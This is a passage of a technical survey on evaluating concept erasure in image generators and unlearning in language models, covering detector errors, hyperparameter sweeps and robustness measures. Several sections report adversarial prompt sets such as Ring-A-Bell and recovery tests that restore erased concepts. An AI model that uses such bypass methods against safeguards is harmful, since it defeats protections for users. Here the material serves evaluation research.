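As with gate thresholds, raising a cut-off reduces false alarms but increases misses. It can also change which method looks best. Suppose method A leaves 10 explicit pictures out of 100, each scoring 0.9, and method B leaves 25 borderline ones, each scoring 0.6. At a cut-off of 0.5, A has 10 failures and B has 25. At 0.8, A still has 10 and B has none.

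The results also depend on how evaluators combine several answers. Chen and colleagues called a picture unsafe if VQA found nudity, violence or horror. If each of the three questions independently produced a false alarm on 5% of harmless pictures, the combined rule would flag 14% of them.

To compare detectors, Chen and colleagues had three experts label images generated from four sets of prompts. The table gives the results for horror. The final column is calculated from the accuracy, recall and F1 scores that Chen and colleagues report.

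| Detector | Agreement with human labels | Horror pictures found | Other pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | 89.3% | 94.8% | about 13% |
| CLIP | 74.6% | 48.2% | about 15% |
| MHSC | 73.6% | 16.0% | about 3% |

MHSC, a detector trained specifically on unsafe pictures, reached 73.6% agreement, which is only slightly better than never flagging anything. A detector that did that would have been right about 71% of the time, because about 29% of the pictures showed horror, as calculated from the same scores.

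Because of these error rates, the same count can imply very different true shares. If a detector flagged 13% of the pictures from an edited model, and its error rates were the same as before erasure, the true share of horror pictures would be about zero for VQA and 77% for MHSC. Chen and colleagues chose VQA for their benchmark, and recommend detectors with adjustable boundaries because people disagree about what counts as unsafe.

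Evaluators must also choose which body parts to count. NudeNet can detect feet, armpits and bellies as well as genitals, breasts and buttocks. A method that removes people altogether would greatly reduce a count of all exposed body parts. Chen and colleagues therefore compared the reduction in sexual body parts with the reduction in others. The reduction in sexual body parts was 12.0 percentage points larger for SLD-Medium but 6.4 points smaller for SalUn, a method that retrains the weights most closely linked to the concept.

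A detector that is also part of the erasure method can give misleading counts, as with Semantic Surgery. Kil and colleagues rescored the same pictures with NudeNet and a vision-language model. On the P4DN nudity prompts, NudeNet flagged 6.0% of the pictures from a combination of two methods, SAFREE and SGF, while the vision-language model found full nudity in 25.8%. For EBSG, the corresponding figures were 9.3% and 2.6%, so the two evaluators rank the methods in opposite orders. The SAFREE and SGF pipeline uses NudeNet during generation, which may partly explain its low NudeNet count. Kil and colleagues developed both EBSG and the protocol on which it does better, so an independent comparison would be useful.

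### Four labels instead of two

A detector that checks only for harmful content can count a ruined image as a successful erasure. Kil and colleagues show examples in which NudeNet classified meaningless noise as safe, and others in which it flagged ordinary swimwear.

They therefore asked a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to assign each picture one of four labels. For nudity, the labels are "not relevant" (no person is present), "safe" (the person is covered), "partial" (some sensitive areas are exposed) and "full" (the nudity is explicit). They count "safe" and "partial" as successes. The "not relevant" label doesn't measure whether a picture matches its prompt, so a relevant picture can still be quite different from what the user asked for.

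On the 60 self-harm prompts, this grading almost reverses the ranking that Q16 gives.

| Method | Flagged by Q16 | Full violation | Not relevant | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 81.7% | 55.0% | 1.7% | 43.3% |
| RECE | 66.7% | 35.0% | 26.7% | 38.3% |
| SAFREE | 21.7% | 61.7% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| SAFREE and SGF | 20.0% | 6.7% | 55.0% | 38.3% |
| SLD-Max | 13.3% | 8.3% | 86.7% | 5.0% |
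| EBSG | 55.0% | 28.3% | 13.3% | 58.3% |

SLD-Max has the best Q16 count in the table but the worst success rate, because most of its pictures contain nothing related to the subject. EBSG has the best success rate, despite having one of the worst Q16 counts.

RECE, which edits the model's weights with a formula, shows the same problem with nudity. On 79 prompts from Ring-A-Bell, an automated tool for bypassing safeguards, RECE produced no full violations, but 45.6% of its pictures contained no person. A detector that checked only for explicit nudity would give RECE a perfect score and rank it above EBSG, which had 2.5% full violations and 1.3% irrelevant pictures. Zero violations in 79 pictures is also compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3.7% at the 95% confidence level.

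Measuring picture quality separately does not solve the problem if the test uses only ordinary prompts, because a method may draw dogs and kitchens well but produce noise whenever a prompt is unsafe. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, which scores methods by the reduction in unsafe pictures, SLD-Max came first out of 13 with 91.8%. In Kil and colleagues' tests, SLD-Max had an average success rate of 39.5% over seven concepts, only slightly better than the 35.0% without erasure. The two evaluations use different prompts and concepts, but how they treat irrelevant pictures probably explains much of the gap.

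The four labels also have boundaries, set in words instead of numbers. A picture of someone who is topless but wearing bottoms counts as "partial", and therefore as a success. A company that bans such pictures would need a stricter standard. If "partial" counted as failure, EBSG would show no improvement on the self-harm prompts. Its 58.3% success rate there consisted of 10.0% "safe" and 48.3% "partial" pictures, and 11.7% were "safe" without erasure. Its average success rate over all seven concepts would still be much higher than without erasure, at 57.4% against 18.3%.

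Kil and colleagues checked the vision-language model's labels against 1,662 votes from 20 people on 400 pictures. For the 328 pictures with at least three votes, the model's label matched the majority vote 62.2% of the time, or 82.6% when "safe" and "partial" were counted as one label. With those labels combined, agreement ranged from 70.0% for harassment to 93.0% for sexual content.

The model mostly erred by labelling too many pictures as full violations. It gave 85 pictures that label, while people gave it to 34. It found 32 of those 34 but also included many that people considered safe or partial. The erasure success rates it produces are therefore probably too low, and small differences between methods may reflect its errors. It was much more reliable at identifying irrelevant pictures. All 79 that it labelled "not relevant" were irrelevant according to the human majority, and it missed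 only four. This supports the finding that strong erasure can ruin pictures, although the human study included only pictures from the original model, SAFREE and EBSG, and none from SLD-Max or RECE.

### Whether the image model still has the concept

A model may still be able to produce a concept that is missing from a picture it generates. Lu and colleagues distinguish between methods that make the concept itself unlikely and methods that steer the model around it. Steering may leave the model able to draw the concept from a different input or starting point.

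The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept when evaluators tested seven erasure methods. "Searched input" means they optimised the input to bring the concept back. In the "unfinished picture" test, the original model performed the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited model completed the rest. "Extra noise" means more randomness during generation.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Searched input | Unfinished picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts recognised |
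|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |

The task-vector method first trains the model to produce the concept more often, then changes the weights in the opposite direction.

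With ordinary prompts, all seven methods would meet a 5% limit on leakage, but under the searched-input test, leakage ranged from 0.6% to 71.2%. The three methods that resisted this search also did the most damage to unrelated concepts.

The results of recovery tests also depend on how many steps the original model performs before the edited model completes the picture. When this number was cut from 10 to 5, recognition fell from 21.2% to 3.2% for STEREO and from 62.1% to 42.7% for UCE. After 10 steps, the unfinished picture may already contain much of the concept's layout, so the edited model can complete it even if it has retained less of the concept. Recognition in the 5-step test is therefore stronger evidence that the edited model itself has kept the concept.

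In another test, the edited models filled in a missing part of a picture that showed the concept. The classifier recognised the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of the completed pictures. These rates don't show that every method failed, because the classifier was given the whole picture, including the parts that the evaluators had left in place. CLIP scores for the filled-in area alone separated the methods better, at 29.5 for the original model, 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO.

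For the extra-noise test, Lu and colleagues generated several pictures and kept the one that best matched the concept. This selection alone can raise the recognition rate. If each picture had an independent 3% chance of showing the concept, at least one of seven would show it 19% of the time. A fair control would select from the same number of pictures generated without the extra noise.

An erasure that holds with one procedure for generating pictures may not hold with another. Classifiers recognised the concept in close to 0% of pictures from ESD-u, ESD-x and UCE with the deterministic procedure that these models normally use, but in 13% to 21% with two common procedures that add some randomness at each step. Part of the increase could again come from selecting the best picture.

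These tests also affect how to interpret results across a range of erasure strengths. As Lu and colleagues strengthened gradient ascent and the task-vector method, the pictures moved steadily away from the concept. With ESD, the change levelled off because the concept's name increasingly had the same effect as an empty prompt. A flat curve at high strengths may therefore mean that the name has lost its effect but the model can still draw the concept.

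Chen and colleagues' results for Safe Latent Diffusion show how much the choice of prompts can change a sweep. The table gives the reduction in images that VQA classified as containing nudity.

| Preset | I2P prompts | Ring-A-Bell prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SLD-Medium | 67.2% | 3.0% |
| SLD-Strong | 91.0% | 51.5% |
| SLD-Max | 97.0% | 93.9% |

On the I2P prompts, the Strong setting looks almost as good as Max. On adversarial prompts, which are designed to get around safeguards, Strong removes only about half of the nudity, and Medium removes almost none. An operating range based only on the I2P results would include settings that fail on the adversarial prompts.

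SLD-Max's high score in this table may not hold elsewhere. Kil and colleagues found that it reduced full violations only from 50.6% to 31.6% on their own Ring-A-Bell prompts. The two groups used different prompts and different detectors, and it is unclear which difference matters more.

A high score against such prompts can also come from damage to the model. MACE, which retrains the model using unsafe pictures, reduced nudity on Ring-A-Bell prompts by 91.9%, but of the 13 methods it also had the worst picture quality and the worst match to ordinary prompts. VQA would count a ruined picture as free of nudity, so MACE's score may partly reflect pictures that show nothing recognisable.

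A model can show low leakage in a recovery test and still retain the concept. Kil and colleagues tried to recover nudity from EBSG by adding noise in 24 ways for each of 79 prompts. They selected the picture that NudeNet rated most unsafe for each prompt, and only one of the 79 was a full violation. But EBSG, like GUARD-IT, never changes the model's weights, so the model still has all its knowledge of nudity. The test shows only that the guidance keeps working when there is more noise.

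## How sweeps are run and constants are chosen

Researchers run sweeps either to find one good setting or to learn how far they can move from it before erasure fails. The second aim needs more care, because researchers can find a good setting without learning much about the settings around it.

### A sweep from start to finish

The researcher first chooses which constants to vary and over what range. A good range is wide enough for the erasure to fail at both ends. *Z-Erase* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) varied a constant called the tolerance from 10⁻⁴ to 1 while erasing two celebrities from an image generator. At the low end the faces hardly changed, and at the high end the pictures had severe artifacts, so the usable values must lie in between.

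Logarithmic spacing, where each value is the same multiple of the one before, suits erasure strengths because going from 1 to 2 usually matters more than going from 100 to 101. Five such values between 0.001 and 0.1 are 0.001, 0.0032, 0.01, 0.032 and 0.1. Even spacing would give 0.001, 0.026, 0.051, 0.075 and 0.1, which leaves no values between 0.001 and 0.026, where erasure might start to work. Even spacing is better suited to layers and cosine thresholds.

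The researcher then fixes everything else, such as the number of generation steps and the detector cut-off, and records the values. A sweep should usually cover more than one concept, since the best guidance scale for EBSG varied fourfold between concepts on the same model. Some prompts should name the concept, some should imply it, and some should be unrelated to it. Generating images from the same random seeds at every setting makes the comparison fairer, and repeating the training with different seeds shows how much the results vary by chance.

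Finally, the researcher scores leakage and retention separately, picks a setting by a rule chosen in advance, and tests that setting again on prompts and seeds not used to choose it.

### How many runs each design needs

A one-at-a-time sweep starts from a default setting and changes a single constant in each run. With three constants at five values each, it needs 13 runs, one for the default and four for each constant. It cannot show how constants interact, such as when a higher gate threshold makes a higher strength acceptable.

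A grid over three constants with five values each tests every combination, which takes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 runs. It shows how the constants interact, but it uses many runs on constants that turn out not to matter and tests only five values of each.

Random search draws every constant at random from its range, so each run tests a new value of each constant. With 29 runs, there is a 95% chance that at least one falls among the best 10% of all settings, regardless of the number of constants.

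Bayesian search fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next setting. It often finds a good setting in a few dozen runs. But it concentrates on promising settings, so it may provide little information about where the operating range ends.

Z-Erase takes about 35 minutes of training per concept on one GPU. The table shows how much training time each design would need at that speed, excluding the time to generate and score images.

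| Design | Settings | One concept, one seed | Ten concepts, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 13 | 8 hours | 9 days |
| Bayesian search (for example) | 25 | 15 hours | 18 days |
| Random search | 29 | 17 hours | 21 days |
| Grid | 125 | 73 hours | 91 days |

For methods that edit the weights with a formula, the edit itself is very fast. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* reports erasing 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds, so 125 such edits would take about nine minutes. Most of the time in such a sweep goes to generating and scoring the pictures.

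### Sampling error and the luckiest setting

Small sweeps can make a constant seem unimportant because they cannot detect moderate differences. In the sweep of EBSG's guidance scale, a success rate of 96.7% meant 58 successes in 60 prompts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 89% to 99%. The similar results between scales of 10 and 100 therefore rule out a collapse, but not a difference of several percentage points. A sweep needs about 320 prompts per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 97% to 92%. Fewer may be enough if every setting uses the same prompts and seeds, because the comparison then depends only on the prompts whose outcome changes.

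Sampling error also makes the limits of an operating range uncertain. Suppose the standard is a success rate of at least 95%. A setting with a true rate of 93% fails that standard, but it has a 39% chance of passing a test of 60 prompts.

Reporting the best of many settings biases the result, just as reporting the best of several probes or runs does. Suppose every setting has a true success rate of 80% and is tested on its own 60 prompts. The table gives the average score of the best-scoring setting.

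| Settings tested | Average score of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 13 | 88% |
| 27 | 90% |
| 125 | 92% |

The winner is the setting whose prompts happened to favor it most, and its expected score on new prompts is 80% again. As with probes tested on the same data, the bias is smaller when all settings share the same prompts. It is also smaller when one setting is truly much better than the rest. A final test on fresh data removes the bias, as long as the researcher doesn't choose again after seeing the result.

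### Eight settings for 100 celebrities

The sweep in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure* changes one constant at a time. The method rotates some of the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and it calculates the rotation from a weighted sum of three matrices:

M = −λₑE + λ₀G + λᵣN

E represents the concepts to erase, G ordinary picture captions, and N related concepts to keep, here other celebrities. The sweep varied each weight around its default (λₑ = 900, λ₀ = 50 and λᵣ = 3). Recognition rates come from a celebrity detector, and FID measures how much the pictures for ordinary captions change.

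| λₑ | λ₀ | λᵣ | Erased faces recognised | Kept faces recognised | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 50 | 3 | 7.70% | 93.48% | 17.61 |
| 900 | 50 | 3 | 3.44% | 94.42% | 18.33 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3 | 2.85% | 93.25% | 19.01 |
| 1,200 | 50 | 3 | 2.03% | 89.73% | 19.69 |
| 900 | 20 | 3 | 3.05% | 94.01% | 21.05 |
| 900 | 80 | 3 | 5.67% | 93.85% | 17.55 |
| 900 | 50 | 1 | 1.84% | 89.57% | 18.63 |
| 900 | 50 | 5 | 6.52% | 94.49% | 18.34 |

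The paper concludes that λₑ mainly affects erasure, λ₀ mainly affects general quality and λᵣ mainly affects the kept celebrities. The table only partly supports this, because raising λᵣ from 1 to 5 increased recognition of the erased faces by 4.7 points, almost as much as lowering λₑ from 1,200 to 600 did (5.7 points).

This overlap follows from the formula, because multiplying all three weights by the same number leaves the rotation unchanged. Only their ratios matter, so raising λₑ from 900 to 1,200 has the same effect as keeping it at 900 and lowering the other two weights by a quarter. The method therefore has only two independent constants. With λₑ fixed, testing five values of each of the others takes 25 runs instead of 125.

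Each recognition rate comes from about 500 pictures, and the paper doesn't report repeating runs with different seeds. Near 94%, the standard error is about one percentage point, so the apparent improvement in recognition of kept faces between λₑ = 600 and 900 could easily be due to chance, as could the differences between 900 and 1,000. The fall to 89.73% at 1,200 is more than two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real.

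The rule for choosing a setting matters as much as these differences. The default has the highest harmonic mean of erasure and retention, but it beats the setting with λ₀ = 20 by only 0.02 points. Picking the setting with the best retention among those with at most 3% leakage would give λₑ = 1,000. Raising the limit to 7% would give λᵣ = 5.

The paper's main result for 100 celebrities uses the default setting and has the same scores as the sweep, so the default was not tested afresh after it was chosen. This probably biases the harmonic mean by no more than about half a point, and the method leads its closest competitor by 1.8 points on that measure. A greater concern is that the kept celebrities appear to be the same 100 people that the edit explicitly protects. If so, the sweep does not show how well the edit preserves other celebrities.

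The paper does not claim that the weights are robust in general, and its other experiments would not support that claim. It uses λₑ = 1,500 for 10 celebrities, 1,200 for 50 and 900 for 100, with the same λ₀ and λᵣ. For artistic styles it uses λₑ = 500 and λ₀ = 100, so the ratio of λₑ to λ₀ ranges from 5 to 30 across tasks.

### Why GrOCE's constants seem to matter little

*GrOCE* (Han, Ge and colleagues, 2025) erases concepts by deleting words from the prompt before it reaches the image generator. It builds a graph that links words with similar meanings and selects the K words most closely connected to the target. It then scores each word in the prompt by its similarity to the selected words, giving less weight to words further away in the graph, and deletes every word that scores above a gate threshold δ. The decay factor γ controls how much distance reduces the weight. At the default of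 0.8, a selected word one link away gets 45% of the weight of the word itself, and a word two links away gets 20%.

Han and colleagues varied K, γ and δ around defaults of 8, 0.8 and 10 while erasing one concept, the cartoon dog Snoopy. They did not vary the constants that determine how the graph is built or how far influence spreads through it, and they report no repeated seeds. They conclude that erasure is effective "across a wide range of hyperparameters". They call the target's CLIP score "consistently high", but a lower score means better erasure, so they probably mean that it was stable.

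This stability may be because the method deletes whole words, so changing a constant has no effect until it changes which words are deleted. If every tested setting removes "Snoopy", every setting gives the same prompt and, with the same seed, the same picture. The main results fit this explanation. The CLIP score for Snoopy was 16.92 whether the method erased him alone, with Mickey Mouse, or with Mickey and SpongeBob. The FID for other characters was exactly 0, as expected if their prompts had not changed.

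So the claim covers prompts that name a single, distinctive character. A harder test would describe Snoopy without naming him, or erase a concept such as violence, for which the choice of related words matters more. The number of words the method can safely select is also limited. When Han and colleagues removed the selection step, Snoopy's CLIP score fell to 14.51, but the FID for other content rose to 426.74. A sweep could look for the point between eight related words and no restriction where the damage to other content becomes severe.

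### What Z-Erase's tolerance controls

Z-Erase trains an image generator with two losses, one for erasing the concept and one for preserving everything else. Many methods give the preservation loss a fixed weight. Jiang and colleagues adjust this weight, λ, after every training step:

new λ = λ + β(rise in preservation loss/α − ε)

Here α is the learning rate, β sets how quickly λ changes, and ε is the tolerance. If the preservation loss rises faster than the tolerance allows, λ increases and the next step protects other content more strongly.

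Adding up these updates shows what ε means in practice. With the published values (α = 0.001, β = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, starting from λ = 0), the final weight is

λ = 100 × (total rise in preservation loss − ε)

if one ignores noise between batches and the requirement that λ cannot be negative. The tolerance is therefore roughly the total rise that the method accepts over the whole run. Training for 2,000 steps with the same ε would double the accepted rise, so a value tuned for one training length may not suit another.

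Jiang and colleagues write that ε is robust from about 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ and needs no fine tuning. But they also say that adjusting ε steadily trades preservation for erasure, so the robustness claim makes sense only if it means that results are acceptable throughout the range. Even then, the experiments support the lower half of the range better than the upper half. Jiang and colleagues recommend 10⁻³ for nudity, violence and artistic styles, and 10⁻² for objects, celebrities and abstract concepts, but no value above 10⁻².

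The sweeps behind the claim cover nudity and the two celebrities. The nudity results are scored on a benchmark of harmful prompts, and the celebrity results are shown as sample pictures. Jiang and colleagues do not report repeating the training with different seeds or sweeping the guidance coefficient, which they fixed at 2. They also varied β and found it made almost no difference.

Testing the same constants on a second generator gives better evidence of robustness. The method reduced nudity detections by about three quarters on both models, from 649 to 161 on Z-Image Turbo and from 628 to 145 on HunyuanImage-3.0, and changed ordinary pictures little. This does not show how wide the range of workable constants is, but the published values are at least a starting point for a similar model.

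### Which examples to tune on

Machine learning researchers usually avoid choosing constants on the data they later use for testing. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) argues that when removing knowledge from a language model, it is legitimate to tune on the forget set, the examples to be removed. A developer who must delete certain records has those records, and can keep checking the model against them until it has forgotten them.

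Dorna and colleagues give each method 27 tuning runs on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, and select the setting with the highest harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. The harmonic mean is low if either score is low. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.5, but their harmonic mean is 0.18.

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, object to scoring a method on its own training examples. They study models that take both pictures and text. Because a concept such as Tokyo Tower can appear from any angle and in any style, a model might stop recognising it in the training photographs but not in others. Their benchmark covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits, and has separate training and test examples for each, in a ratio of 5 to 10. The gap between training and test results was much larger for questions with pictures than for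 questions with text alone.

Like Dorna and colleagues, Chew and colleagues choose constants on the training examples. They keep the test examples for the final score, so the dispute between the two groups is about what that score should measure.

For a password or a credit card number, the forget set is the whole target, so Chew and colleagues accept that testing on the training examples may be adequate. The wording of the questions should still vary, since simple paraphrases raised scores on supposedly forgotten material tenfold in a study cited by Dorna and colleagues. For nudity, an artistic style or a landmark, the examples are only a sample of the concept, so the final test needs new ones. Tests of retention always need new examples, because no list can include everything a model should keep.

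Tuning constants on the training examples can favour settings that suppress those examples without generalising, even if the final test uses separate examples. A third set, used only to choose constants, would avoid this and leave the test set untouched.

The selection rule can also produce odd choices. Chew and colleagues subtract average accuracy on the forget examples from average accuracy on the retain examples. An unchanged model scores about zero under this rule, and so does one that has lost all knowledge equally. If every setting that causes real forgetting lowers retain accuracy more than forget accuracy, the rule selects a setting that barely changes the model. This may explain their result for the KL Min method on Qwen3-VL-8B. At the selected setting, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about pictures of the forgotten concepts was 88.81%, compared with 88.82% before. The harmonic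 mean would give an unchanged model a low score, because a high score requires some forgetting.

Even when every method gets the same number of runs, the choice of search range can put one at a disadvantage. For RMU, Dorna and colleagues tested three learning rates, three steering coefficients (1, 10 and 100) and three layers (6, 11 and 16) of a 16-layer Llama model. A third of the runs therefore used the last layer, where a version of RMU had already failed on three other language models.

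### Cheap scores for tuning

The best evaluation is often too expensive to repeat at every setting. If one full evaluation, scored by a large language model or by people, costs $180, evaluating all 125 settings in a grid would cost $22,500. A researcher could score every setting with a cheap surrogate, such as a detector or a multiple-choice test, and pay for full evaluations of only the best three, which would cost $540. One more evaluation on fresh data would bring the total to $720.

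A surrogate metric only needs to rank the settings correctly, but it can get the ranking wrong where it matters most. For example, a nudity detector can give a good score to a setting that ruins the images. It is therefore worth running a few full evaluations across the range, including both ends, before using the surrogate to choose a setting.

Dorna and colleagues tested 12 surrogate metrics systematically. They trained 30 models with the knowledge to be forgotten and 30 without it, then measured how well each metric separated the two groups. ROUGE, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the expected one, had an AUROC of 0.79. Extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer a model must be given before it can complete the rest, reached 0.92. Extraction strength takes little more compute than ROUGE, and a sweep that relied on it would go wrong less often.

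Dorna and colleagues' full evaluation measures forgetting, utility and privacy. The privacy part compares the erased model with one trained without the forget set. A real developer would not have that second model, so they leave privacy out of the surrogate score they use to choose constants. The table shows how this omission can affect results by comparing the full and surrogate scores for three methods and for the model trained without the forget set.

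| Model | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Score without privacy | Score with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.87 | 0.009 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Never saw the forget set | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

GradDiff, which trains a model to make the forgotten answers less likely, ranked first of eight methods without the privacy score and last with it. Including the score moved SimNPO, a gentler variant of the same idea, from sixth to first. The model that never saw the forget set has a surrogate score of only 0.47, calculated from its forgetting and utility, because it can still get some answers partly right. A sweep that maximises this surrogate therefore rewards erasing more than is needed to match that model. Limiting the credit for forgetting would reduce the problem, but a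 developer would first need to estimate how a model without the knowledge behaves, perhaps from the model's answers to similar questions about people it has never encountered.

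## Judging robustness when results depend on tuned constants

The constants used in a comparison can decide which method wins. Chew and colleagues compared two methods, RMU and KL Min, for making LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes pictures and text, forget a set of concepts. KL Min trains the model to make the forgotten answers less likely and penalises changes to its other answers. Both methods used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights during training. The researchers scored each method by its average result on concepts to keep minus its average on concepts to forget, measured on new examples. RMU won clearly at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, where KL Min seemed to have no effect, but KL Min won by a wide margin at 5 × 10⁻⁵.

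A researcher who tried only one of these learning rates would not have noticed the problem. Chew and colleagues reviewed eight earlier benchmarks for models of this kind. They list five as using one shared configuration for every method and two as tuning each method separately, and they found no information for the eighth. One of the two is PEBench, but their introduction describes it as using shared settings.

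### What separate tuning changed

Chew and colleagues then searched for good constants for each of nine methods, on LLaVA and on Qwen3-VL-8B. The table gives the resulting scores, calculated from their results on six types of question, weighted equally.

| Method | How it makes the model forget | LLaVA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | makes forgotten answers less likely, trains on the rest | 60.9 | 53.6 |
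| IDK | trains the model to decline to answer | 34.4 | 31.4 |
| KL Min | makes forgotten answers less likely, penalises other changes | 34.0 | 0.6 |
| SCRUB | moves predictions away from the original model's | 31.1 | 59.0 |
| RMU | replaces representations with a meaningless vector | 17.9 | 31.3 |
| MANU | removes neurons | 4.2 | 21.6 |
| LLMU | trains on unrelated answers | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Gradient ascent | makes forgotten answers less likely | 0.0 | −0.6 |
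| NPO | the same, with a push that fades | −0.1 | −1.2 |

Thirty of the 36 pairs of methods rank in the same order on LLaVA and Qwen, and all six exceptions involve KL Min or SCRUB. In the original pair, KL Min beat RMU by 16 points on LLaVA and lost to it by 31 on Qwen, so separate tuning did not produce a ranking that holds for both models.

The hyperparameter search may have caused this reversal. On both models, KL Min did best at the highest learning rate Chew and colleagues tried for it, which was 5 × 10⁻⁵ on LLaVA but only 2 × 10⁻⁵ on Qwen. For RMU on Qwen, they searched up to 5 × 10⁻⁵. KL Min had no visible effect on LLaVA at 10⁻⁵, so it may have needed a higher learning rate on Qwen than any they tried.

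The same doubt applies to other methods. Eight of the nine have a learning rate, and on each model six of the eight selected values were at the edge of the range tested, nearly always the upper edge. When the best value is at the edge, a better one may lie outside. For one group of concepts on Qwen, for example, three of IDK's four learning rates left accuracy on the forgotten material almost unchanged, and only the highest worked. The sweep therefore shows where IDK starts to work but not where it starts to do damage.

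GradDiff led MANU here by 57 points on LLaVA and 32 on Qwen, although an earlier benchmark had ranked MANU higher. A wider search would have to improve MANU greatly to reverse that lead, so this result is safer than the order of LLMU and KL Min on Qwen, which rests on a 0.6-point difference from a single random seed.

### Ways to measure robustness

The table below gives invented figures for two methods of erasing concepts from image generators, A and B, at five erasure strengths. Leakage is the share of pictures that still show the concept, and retention is the share of other requests the model still fulfils. The score is the harmonic mean of retention and 100% minus leakage. A setting passes if leakage is at most 5% and retention is at least 80%.

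| Strength | A: leakage | A: retention | A: score | B: leakage | B: retention | B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 95% | 73.5 | 15% | 92% | 88.4 |
| 2 | 12% | 93% | 90.4 | 5% | 89% | 91.9 |
| 4 | 1% | 92% | 95.4 | 4% | 87% | 91.3 |
| 8 | 0% | 70% | 82.4 | 3% | 84% | 90.0 |
| 16 | 0% | 40% | 57.1 | 2% | 76% | 85.6 |

Suppose a researcher also applies each method at its best strength to a new concept. The next table compares A and B on several measures.

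| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 95.4 | 91.9 |
| Strengths that pass | 4 | 2, 4 and 8 |
| Share of settings that fail | 80% | 40% |
| Lowest score | 57.1 | 85.6 |
| Wins at equal strength | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Leakage on the new concept | 22% | 5% |

A has the best single score, and B does better on everything else. Each measure leaves something out, however.

The width of the operating range is the ratio of the highest passing strength to the lowest. For B it is at least 4, but the true lower limit is between 1 and 2 and the upper limit is between 8 and 16, so the width could be almost 16. For A, the limits lie on either side of 4, and the width could be from just above 1 to almost 4. A coarse sweep therefore gives only a rough estimate of the width. The width also does not show where the range is, and a wide range is of little use to someone who cannot predict its location.

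The share of settings that fail depends on which settings the researcher includes. If the sweep covered only strengths of 2, 4 and 8, A would fail at two of the three and B at none. If it covered 3.9, 4 and 4.1, A would probably pass at all three. This share is informative only if the researcher declares the range in advance and can justify it, for example because earlier papers used the same values.

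The lowest score has a similar weakness, because a single extreme setting determines it. Restricting the range to strengths from 2 to 8 raises A's lowest score from 57.1 to 82.4. The lowest score also doesn't show what went wrong. A's comes from damage to other content at a strength of 16, but its worst leakage, 40%, occurs at a strength of 1. Someone who wants to remove dangerous material should look at the worst leakage separately.

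A trade-off curve does not show which value of the constant produced each point. A looks better on such a plot because its point at a strength of 4 has lower leakage than every point of B and at least as much retention. The plot does not show that A fails at the next strength tested above or below 4. It shows how well a method can perform, but gives little information about how precisely a user must set the constant.

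Ranking stability is the share of settings at which the same method wins. B wins at four of the five strengths, but the same strength value may not have an equally large effect in both methods. Comparing every setting of A with every setting of B avoids assuming that it does, and A wins 8 of those 25 comparisons. Neither count includes the size of the margins, so a method that wins most comparisons by tiny amounts could still lose the others by large ones.

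A transfer test applies constants chosen for one concept or model to another. The best way to measure the resulting loss in performance is to compare the method with a version retuned for the new case. If A had only 2% leakage on the new concept when retuned to a strength of 8, the method would be sound and only its original setting would have failed to transfer. A small loss does not by itself show that a method works, because a method that does badly at every setting also loses little in transfer.

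Some constants transfer between models better than others. Kil and colleagues chose far smaller EBSG scales for FLUX.1 than for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but their gate thresholds, which apply to a cosine, stayed between 0.35 and 0.6 on all three image models. A method whose constants are ratios or angles should therefore need less retuning.

The number of unlearning epochs may transfer poorly from invented knowledge to real knowledge. Chew and colleagues taught models about fictitious people and landmarks, then used the same NPO settings to make them forget both the fictitious ones and real ones. The models lost most of the invented knowledge in the first epoch but lost knowledge of real people and landmarks much more slowly. A number of epochs tuned on a benchmark such as TOFU, which covers only fictitious authors, could be too few to erase what a model learned in its original training.

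### A failure rate and its threshold

Many methods erase a concept by redirecting it to another one, called the anchor, so a request for a cat might produce a dog. In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often different anchors fail. They erased about 100 concepts in each of three categories with seven kinds of anchor, including related concepts, unrelated ones and an empty prompt. They counted an anchor as a failure if it reduced the model's response to the concept by less than 0.035.

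| Category | Average reduction | Share of the response that remained | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artistic styles | 0.043 | 85.7% | 34.7% |
| Objects | 0.055 | 81.1% | 10.9% |
| Celebrities | 0.877 | 7.2% | 3.3% |

They conclude that celebrities are less sensitive to the anchor than objects and styles. The large differences in the remaining response support this, but the failure rates are harder to interpret because the threshold is close to the average reduction for styles and objects. If the reductions were normally distributed, raising the threshold from 0.035 to 0.045 would increase the failure rate from 35% to about 54% for styles and from 11% to about 27% for objects, but would barely change it for celebrities.

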